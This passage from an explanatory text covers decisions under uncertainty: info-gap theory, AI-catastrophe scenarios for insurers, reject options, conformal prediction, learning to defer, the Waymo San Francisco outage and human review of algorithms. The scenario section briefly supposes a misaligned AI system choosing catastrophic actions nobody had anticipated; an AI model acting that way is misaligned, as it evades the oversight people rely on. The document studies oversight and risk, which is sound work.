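The ranking of two plans under info-gap theory can depend on the best guess, as a choice between two substations shows. The compact one gives acceptable results if demand changes by anything from −10% to +50%. The large one does so from 0% to +200%, but loses too much money if demand falls. If the best guess is growth of 20%, the compact substation has a robustness of 30 percentage points, because the guess can be wrong by that much in either direction before the results become unacceptable. The large one has a robustness of only 20 points,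 because demand falls if the guess is more than 20 points too high. Info-gap theory therefore ranks the compact substation higher, although the large one works over a range more than three times as wide. If the best guess were 60%, the compact substation would be unacceptable and the large one would have a robustness of 60 points.

Ben-Haim (2010) had already answered the criticism that the theory is only local. He writes that the sets around the best guess usually expand without limit, so the analysis is not confined to small errors. He accepts that a different guess will usually change the decision, but denies that the theory assumes the guess is correct, since its purpose is to work out how wrong the guess can be. He also points to theorems showing that, under particular conditions, any change that makes a plan more robust also makes it more likely to succeed.

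The reply does not address the substation example. The sets may expand without limit, but the calculation stops at a plan's first failure, so it does not count the large substation's success at 50%, 100% or 200% growth. The theorems would help only if the operator could show that their conditions hold, which requires knowing something about how likely different errors are. Sniedovich's criticism is right when the starting guess is wild, but when the guess rests on real evidence, it is useful to know how large an error a plan can tolerate. An operator using the method should repeat it from several defensible guesses and look at the whole range over which each plan works.

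The two also disagree about whether info-gap theory is new. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* classifies it as a simple case of maximin. Ben-Haim agrees that one can always describe info-gap choices in that form, but says that info-gap theory, unlike maximin, does not require the decision-maker to know how large the uncertainty is.

### Written scenarios for AI catastrophes

Robust decision-making needs a simulator, and nobody has a reliable one for the disasters that advanced AI might cause. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using written stories instead. One group writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much damage it would do. An agency adds their estimates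 to those for disasters that have already happened, publishes the result and commissions another story.

The model for Carpenter and colleagues' proposal is a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The instructions give the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind direction, so insurers can check which of their customers are in the contaminated area. The programme mainly asks for the cost of an attack, not its likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate both, though likelihood is probably harder to estimate for a kind of attack that has never happened.

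Their mathematics is standard in insurance. If events of type k happen λₖ times a year on average, and each causes an average loss of ξₖ, the expected annual loss is

λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + … + λₙξₙ

Suppose the underwriters imagine one disaster that they expect every 200 years, causing a $10 billion loss, and another that they expect every 1,000 years, causing a $100 billion loss. The expected losses are $50 million and $100 million a year, or $150 million together. Carpenter and colleagues compare this estimate with the estimate of an analyst who does not imagine disasters systematically and accounts for only a fraction of the risk. If that fraction is a fifth, she estimates $30 million a year, and they would count the missing $120 million as her bias.

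However, Carpenter and colleagues measure that bias against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk. If the second disaster happens only once in 10,000 years, the true figure is $60 million. The underwriters are then wrong by $90 million and the unimaginative analyst by only $30 million. Carpenter and colleagues consider over-anxious estimates, and they keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can dismiss a vivid but implausible story. That helps only if the underwriters can tell which stories are implausible, but they would have few past cases to learn from.

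*Dark Speculation* proposes a procedure and models it mathematically, but doesn't test it or estimate the risk from AI. The likelihoods and losses would be guesses at first, and Carpenter and colleagues note that no real event would show whether the estimated losses were right. The stories might be more useful than the numbers, because a detailed account shows where someone could have intervened. In the subway story, the AI company could have spotted the request for a nerve agent, or the laboratory could have noticed the missing chemicals. Publishing such accounts may also help attackers, and Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might choose actions nobody had written about.

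### Futures that nobody generates

All these methods can find a plan's weaknesses only in futures that the analysts or their tools can produce. Lempert and colleagues hope that a sufficiently varied set will contain something close enough to the real future for a robust plan to work, but simulating more futures cannot prove that the set is varied enough. A million runs of the grid simulator would still miss an epidemic if nobody had included one. Even the listed factors are hard to cover, because ten factors with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million.

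Lempert and colleagues partly addressed this by asking a group of advisers to imagine surprises that broke with current trends, then adding these to the simulator and testing the plan again. Language models can also suggest surprises with little effort, though several copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. The operator can measure the problem by listing the ten worst disruptions that her grid and similar grids have had, and checking how many her simulator could have produced before anyone added them by name. If it could have produced only six, she should expect it to miss some future disruptions too, and keep spare capacity that does not depend on knowing what they will be.

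## Building a system that recognises its limits and hands over

An automated system can abstain from a case and hand it to a person or a fallback, such as a safe default. This helps in futures that nobody simulated, but only if the system detects that it is likely to be wrong and somebody is free to take the case.

### When to hand over

C. K. Chow, a computer scientist, worked out the basic rule in 1970. Let p be the chance that the system's answer is wrong, Cₑ the cost of an error and Cᵣ the cost of a review. A review, like the walker's detour, is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss from going ahead, so the system should hand over when

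p · Cₑ > Cᵣ, or p > Cᵣ / Cₑ

If an error costs 100 and a review costs 5, the system should hand over whenever its chance of error is above 5%.

The system's decision depends only on the range the probability falls in, as with the choice between kinds of automation on the power grid. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a question has two possible answers and a review counts as a fifth as bad as an error. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and hands over in between.

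*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rule so that the cost of a review can vary from case to case. The simplest form of the rule assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they get 3% of cases wrong, handing over costs 5 + 0.03 × 100 = 8, and the threshold rises to 8%.

The decision then depends on the estimate of p. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow assumed the probabilities were known, which they rarely are, and later work by Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. Suppose a system estimates a 2% chance of error in each of 1,000 cases, but the true figure is 10%. It acts on all of them, and its 100 errors cost 10,000. Reviewing every case would have cost 5,000.

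### Estimating the chance of error

Many systems attach a probability to each answer. To check whether these probabilities are calibrated, engineers can take past cases that the system did not train on, group answers with similar probabilities, and count how many were right. If answers marked 95% were right only 85% of the time, the engineers can relabel them as 85%. But calibration is not enough for choosing which cases to hand over. A system that is wrong in 8% of cases and always reports 92% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

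Another method is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and see how far they disagree. Suppose five models put the chance that a scan shows a tumour at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%, an average of 40%. The wide spread suggests that the training data contained few scans like this one. If all five had given 40%, the likely explanation would be that the scan itself is unclear. Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because the models may share an error, as the runs of a single ensemble forecast may.

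*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction between two reasons for a system to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the inputs do not settle the answer, or the model is too simple to capture the pattern. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken, conditions have drifted, or an attacker has designed the input to mislead.

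Software can detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far each one lies from the training data. If the patients in the data had an average age of 60 with a standard deviation of 10 years, a 12-year-old is 4.8 standard deviations away. Practical detectors use many measurements together, because each one may be ordinary when the combination is not, as with an adult's height and a toddler's weight. Engineers set the cut-off using familiar cases. A cut-off that accepts 99% of these will raise ten false alarms in every 1,000 familiar cases.

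Such a detector can be placed in front of any existing system as a filter. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate filter often performs worse than one that uses the system's output, because it cannot learn from the system's mistakes. An input's distance from the training data also doesn't reliably predict error. A photograph may have an odd background that is irrelevant to the answer, while a cough caused by a new virus can look like the coughs in the training data.

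### Conformal prediction

The mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that includes the true one a chosen share of the time. A hospital could use the common version of the method on diagnoses.

1. It chooses α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the true answer, and puts aside n calibration cases with known answers that the model did not train on. Suppose α is 10% and n is 99.
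2. It scores how badly the model did on each calibration case. A usual score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or the 90th score. Call it q, and suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, it includes every diagnosis whose score would be q or less, which here means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

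If the model gives one patient a 90% probability of pneumonia, 7% of bronchitis and 3% of a blood clot, the set contains only pneumonia and the system may act. If the figures for another patient are 45%, 35% and 20%, the set contains all three diagnoses and the system hands over.

The guarantee is

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

provided that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. This means that every order in which the 100 cases could have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted list, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which simply produces longer sets.

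But the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 90% of patients have common diseases, the sets could include the true diagnosis for 95% of those patients and only 45% of patients with rare diseases, and still reach 90% overall. The error rate can also exceed 10% when a system acts only on sets with a single answer. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, 500 sets have one answer and 500 list every possible answer. The full lists always include the right answer, so all 100 permitted misses could fall among the 500 cases on which the system acts. That would be a 20% error rate, four times the threshold calculated above. The hospital should therefore measure the error rate on single-answer cases directly.

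Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new scores are no longer equally likely to take any position. If conditions change so that only 70% of new scores are at or below q, the sets include the true answer only 70% of the time, though they may look the same as before.

One repair is to weight the calibration cases to match the new patients. If severe cases made up 10% of the calibration data but are half of the new patients, each severe case gets a weight of 5 and each mild case a weight of 5/9. This assumes that the link between symptoms and diseases has stayed the same, that the calibration data include every kind of new case, and that someone can estimate the weights.

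A different repair adjusts the value of α that the system uses after each outcome:

next α = current α + γ · (target α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the true answer and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes later sets longer, and each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when there are nine successes for every miss, so the long-run miss rate stays close to 10% even if conditions change. However, the system has to learn the true answer soon after each case, and it may miss far more than 10% of the time just after a change.

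### Learning to defer

A doubtful case may still be best left to the system if people do even worse on it. In learning to defer, engineers train a system on past cases that include people's decisions as well as the right answers, so that it learns to hand over the cases on which people do better. If the system's chance of error is p and the person's is h, handing over is worthwhile when

p − h > Cᵣ / Cₑ

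With the earlier costs, the system should hand over cases only when its error rate is more than five percentage points higher than the doctors'. If the system is wrong about 20% of a certain kind of X-ray and doctors are wrong about 18%, it should keep those cases. If the figures are 8% and 1%, it should hand them over.

What the system learns from the records holds only for the people in them and the conditions they worked in. Suppose the system would misread 10% of faint fractures and hands all of them to a senior radiologist, who misreads 2%. She retires, and her replacement misreads 16%. The X-rays look the same, so the system continues to hand them over, and the hospital pays for reviews that make its decisions worse. The same can happen if the first radiologist stays but has two minutes for each image instead of ten. If a new kind of injury appears, the records contain no evidence about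 whether the system or the radiologist would read it better.

Ordinary records often contain only one decision for each case, so the hospital may not notice the change. It can send a small random sample of cases to both the system and the doctors, compare their error rates as the correct answers become known, and retrain the system when the difference between those rates has changed.

### Language models' knowledge of their own errors

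A language model can state how confident it is in an answer. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested how informative these statements are when they come from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 texts in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

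A model that is good at a task has more information with which to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so the researchers had to separate the two abilities. They measured skill at the task by

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If a model labels 84% of written sentences as written, and also 16% of spoken ones, its d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2. They then calculated meta-d′, which is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the model used only part of the information available to it.

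The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. All three models' ratings were informative in every task, but none was ideal. A more common measure of self-knowledge followed skill at the task so closely (a rank correlation of 0.9) that it could reverse a comparison. DeepSeek scored higher on that measure with positive and negative texts than Mistral did with speech and writing, but Mistral had the higher ratio. A buyer who tests a model on easy cases may therefore overrate how well it will flag its errors on hard ones.

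The models used the full confidence scale only in the first task, and Mistral sometimes used essentially two of the five levels. Two levels give an operator only one place to put a cut-off, but they can still be useful if she measures the error rate at each. Suppose a model gives its top rating to 700 of 1,000 past cases and is wrong in 3% of those and 9% of the other 300. With the earlier costs, acting on every case costs 4,800 and reviewing every case costs 5,000. Acting on the 700 and reviewing the 300 costs 2,100 + 1,500 = 3,600.

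In another experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 became less likely to give that answer in all three tasks, moving its dividing line between the answers to more than 0.6 standard deviations from the neutral point. For a model with a d′ of 2, a shift of 0.6 would reduce false alarms from 16% to 5%, but also hits from 84% to 66%. The other two models usually shifted in the right direction too, though some changes were small or uncertain.

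The models had to choose one of two answers, so these experiments did not test whether a model would hand a case over. The experiments also did not cover hallucination, in which a model presents a falsehood as undisputed fact. No threshold on stated confidence would catch that kind of error.

In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether 20 language models would decline to answer questions that had no known answer, rested on a false premise or left out necessary details. Larger models did little better, and extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average. David Louapre's Eleusis benchmark, which Servajean and Servajean describe, tests when a model commits to an answer. The model plays cards to discover a hidden rule, and loses points both for wrong guesses and for waiting too long. Some models guessed recklessly and others cautiously. A buyer should repeat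 both tests on current models, as with the tests of choices under ambiguity.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, relies on handover every day. Its remote staff answer questions that the cars send, but do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. A car can reject the advice, although in at least one case a car followed a wrong answer and illegally passed a school bus. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

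On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation and wait for the reply. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) writes that signals began to fail at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and replies slowed, leaving some cars waiting at junctions. But the head of the city's emergency department said at a hearing, reported by The Voice of San Francisco, that problems with the cars had begun almost immediately.

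At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate.

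Despite the high success rate, at least three cars hindered emergency services, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by the county transport authority (SFCTA). One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed the hotline, so the same surge held up both the cars' requests for help and the city's reports of blocked roads.

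Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. This seems right, because each request was reasonable on its own. The designers had provided for dark traffic signals, but the number of cars meeting them at once was unfamiliar, and a detector using only one car's inputs could not have detected that.

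More staff might not have been enough. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the stopped cars were blocking one another, so freeing one might mean moving another first. That is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, which remote help depends on.

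### Sizing the fallback

An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. A company has 1,000 cars, each of which sends an average of 0.4 requests for help an hour on a normal day, and 20 reviewers who can each clear 30 requests an hour. About 400 requests arrive each hour, and the reviewers can handle 600. If the requests are independent, the hourly total has a standard deviation of about √400 = 20, so the spare capacity of 200 requests appears to give the company a margin of ten standard deviations.

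Then the power fails, and each car asks three times an hour. The reviewers now receive 3,000 requests an hour but can answer only 600, so the backlog grows by 2,400 an hour. After one hour, a car that joins the end of the queue will wait 2,400 / 600 = 4 hours. The margin disappears because a power cut makes all the cars ask at the same time. To keep up, the company would need 100 reviewers, five times as many as it has, or a way to remove four-fifths of the requests. Removing them is often possible in a crisis, because many of the requests are the same question and one person can answer it for the whole fleet.

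Waymo chose this kind of repair. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an alert, and staff can mark an area as having a power cut. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars notified of a regional outage do not need to request confirmation at dark signals. This is consistent with Chow's rule, since the long delays were a reason to request fewer reviews. But it removes a check when the streets are most disordered, so Waymo needs to measure how often cars make mistakes at junctions they now cross without confirmation.

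It also helps only with power cuts. In July 2026 the mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless cars in emergencies and at major events, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on Independence Day, ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports. In floods, a system can be too ready either to stop or to continue. Waymo paused its service in the city in November after cars stopped in flooded streets. In May it had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio, Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports.

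Stopping is safe for some decisions and dangerous for others. If a system abstains on a loan application, the applicant usually waits, but a car that stops in a junction affects everyone behind it. Suppose that, with the earlier costs of 100 for an error and 5 for a review, each minute of waiting costs 1 more. With a two-minute wait, handing over costs 7, so the car should do it when the chance of error exceeds 7%. With a four-hour wait, handing over costs 245, more than the error itself, so by Chow's rule the car should drive on even if a mistake is certain.

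The absurd result comes from giving the car only two options. It needs a third that is safer than guessing and less disruptive than waiting, such as pulling over out of the traffic. Waymo eventually told its fleet to do this, but the car must be able to do it without help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven driverless vehicle companies, points out that plans to pull over when the connection fails assume the car can get off the road without remote guidance. A system controlling a ventilator or an aircraft cannot just stop, so it needs a different third option.

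The company therefore has to plan its fallback for a day when every case is unfamiliar, and average demand is almost no guide to such a day. Outsiders can't check whether it has done so without knowing how often its cars request help, which all seven companies refused to tell the senator. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Koopman also wants proof that operators could handle an earthquake. A company could rehearse for one by having every car in a simulation request help at once, with the usual number of reviewers on duty and the mobile network down, and timing how long the last car takes to get out of the way.

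## Giving the decision to a person

When a system hands a case to a person, or a law requires a person to approve its decisions, the result depends on whether that person can improve on the system's answer. Researchers have measured this in courts, a child-welfare office and many laboratories. Most people make decisions worse when they overrule a good algorithm, but some make them better, depending partly on what they know and how the organisation has set up the review.

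### What a person can add

The most obvious thing a person can add is a fact the model never received, such as the broken leg of Meehl's cinema-goer. A broken leg is easy to verify and nearly decisive. If the formula gives a 90% chance that the man will go to the cinema, the injury reduces it to almost nothing, whatever his habits. A headache might reduce the chance only to 80%, so the best prediction would still be that he goes. In 1989 Meehl and two colleagues warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, in effect treating facts like the headache as if they were decisive.

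A person may also recognise a new kind of case, as when a doctor realises that a patient's illness is not on the system's list of diagnoses. Or the aim may have changed. A route-planning program picks the fastest route to the hospital, but an ambulance crew carrying someone with a spinal injury may prefer the smoothest route.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

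Petrov's decision is a good argument for having a person who can stop an irreversible action, but it doesn't show how well officers judge alarms. No American attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would also have been right every time. Other famous overrides went badly. In 1979 a cooling failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania set off the automatic safety system, which started emergency pumps. The operators thought too much water was flowing and shut the pumps off, and more than a third of the uranium core melted (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*).

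Overrides help only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces, so an evaluation has to count both. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who spots 90% of its errors and wrongly reverses 10% of its right answers corrects 90 cases and spoils another 90, which leaves the number of errors unchanged. As the system improves, the reviewer has to be more selective for her overrides to help. If the system gets only 10 cases wrong, the same reviewer corrects 9 and spoils 99, leaving 100 errors instead of 10.

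### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) counted both kinds of override by bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges often overruled its recommendations.

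Nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, which makes it hard to compare judges with an algorithm. But the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so all the judges saw a similar mix of defendants, and the lenient ones released people like those the strict ones detained. Angelova and colleagues used the trend from strict to lenient judges to estimate how often defendants below a given risk score would have misbehaved if all of them had been released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, they compared her results with the estimated results of releasing the 80 with the lowest scores, so that being lenient did not by itself make a judge look worse.

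On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. Ninety per cent did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, points out that there were only 62 judges, so the group that did better was about six people.

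The better judges had no more years of experience than the weaker ones, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

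Overrides can also change who benefits from an algorithm. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and racial gaps in release before trial widened. In Virginia, following a risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges systematically departed from it, which prevented some of this harm. A score for overrides therefore has to cover everything the decision is supposed to achieve, which may be more than accurate prediction.

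### Screeners who were shown the wrong score

The best evidence for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The county later discovered that some of the inputs had been wrong, often because a database query had returned zero instead of the real count. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what the workers had done when they saw the wrong ones.

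Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, but only about 30% of the others, so they had not simply followed the displayed score. The investigations also supported their choices, because social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed scores had been too low and to 15% of the others in that range.

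The workers were less good at overriding scores that were too high. The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case that had it. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those given it in error.

These results are compatible with the bail study. The child-welfare scores lacked information that the workers could look up, so many of the errors were true broken-leg cases. In the bail study, the judges mostly disagreed with predictions that the algorithm had calculated correctly. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that the child-welfare workers had time to examine the records and had learnt to screen calls before the score existed. The researchers could not tell whether workers hired later would do as well.

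### People and AI working together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

The loss was 0.27 when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the gain was 0.19, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more than the type of task. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research team whose work they include found both patterns in experiments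 with the same design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, human review works worst when the system is better than the staff, which is also when organisations are most likely to buy one.

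The experiments ended in 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second comparison rests on far less evidence. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is promising for dividing the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

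Results vary enormously between experiments around both averages. Choosing the better of two performers after seeing the results also overstates its ability a little, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. More importantly for high-stakes decisions, the experiments mainly measure performance on ordinary cases. Suppose that review causes four extra errors in every 1,000 ordinary cases, and that each error does 100 units of harm while a disaster would do a million. Review is still worthwhile if it prevents more than one disaster in every 2.5 million cases, but no experiment on bird photographs can show whether it does.

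### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A reviewer facing a new kind of case may need to say that nobody knows the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this effect with 3,132 people. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong, so delegating the questions to it was never sensible.

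In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions without payment for accuracy, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Some people must therefore have given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, was higher with AI, rising from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale without payment for accuracy and from 38 to 74 when accuracy affected people's pay.

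The last three experiments tested whether money would help. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined. The third experiment, which also recorded confidence, mentioned the payments only once, at the start. The fourth reminded people of them before every question, dropped the confidence ratings in case they had encouraged guessing, and gave these results:

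| Fourth experiment | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment made people consult the AI less often and improved the answers of those who had it, but they still declined far less often than people without it. At these rates, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 3 cents. The results were much the same in the fifth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

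The stakes were tiny, the participants were not professionals, and the advice was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right. Still, a system that passes on a doubtful case with its best guess may discourage the reviewer from admitting that she doesn't know the answer.

### Why reviewers miss errors

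Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should check it. It leads them to miss problems the machine didn't flag (errors of omission) and to follow wrong recommendations despite evidence against them (errors of commission). The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car crash into an object on the road.

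People can also trust machines too little. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, reports experiments in which 89 people used artificial advisers less than they could have. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore just replace too much trust with too little.

Complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse. A reviewer who has to approve 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read the file, let alone find the fact missing from it. A backlog reduces that time further.

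People who only supervise a machine also lose skill, because they get little practice at the task. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time.

A reviewer may also take the blame for failures she could hardly have prevented. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. At Three Mile Island, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, but the press blamed human error. The prospect of blame can also affect decisions. If a judge releases someone an algorithm rated dangerous and that person commits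 a crime, she must explain herself alone, so following the score is safer for her even when she has good reason to doubt it.

### Whether human oversight protects anyone

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a rule that officials can satisfy by approving whatever the machine recommends. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, which relies on them overriding the algorithm, and overrides often do harm. Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", which usually means that reviewers should understand the algorithm and not rely on it too much. But explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

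Green also objects that these policies make bad algorithms look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score unless it is allowed to change some sentences, and then its accuracy matters. Green wants agencies to show evidence that both the algorithm and the proposed human review work, and to get public approval before using either.

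The reply is that most of this evidence concerns badly designed review. The Allegheny workers corrected many errors because they had the records, time and training, and a few judges beat the algorithm. Green accepts that better design could help and that nobody knows by how much. But he doubts that it can solve the whole problem, because judging a prediction made by a more accurate system is harder than making one's own. His argument is strongest when reviewers predict the same thing again from the same facts, and much weaker when they look for facts the system lacks. In either case, Green is right that the organisation should have to show that its reviewers help.

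### Designing the review

A reviewer should record her own view before she sees the system's output. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. She should be able to enter "I don't know". The screen should list the facts the system used, so that she can look for what it missed. The case can proceed if she and the system agree, but should get more time or a second reviewer if they disagree. If forming an independent view of every case would take too long, the organisation can require it for cases the system hands over and for a random sample of the rest.

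The reviewer should also give a reason for each override, which she can mark on the form as a missing or wrong fact, a new kind of case, or a different aim. Someone else can check a missing fact immediately, and if many overrides cite the same missing fact, engineers can add it to the model. However, if only overrides require paperwork, tired reviewers will tend to approve everything, so the organisation should ask for reasons for some approvals too.

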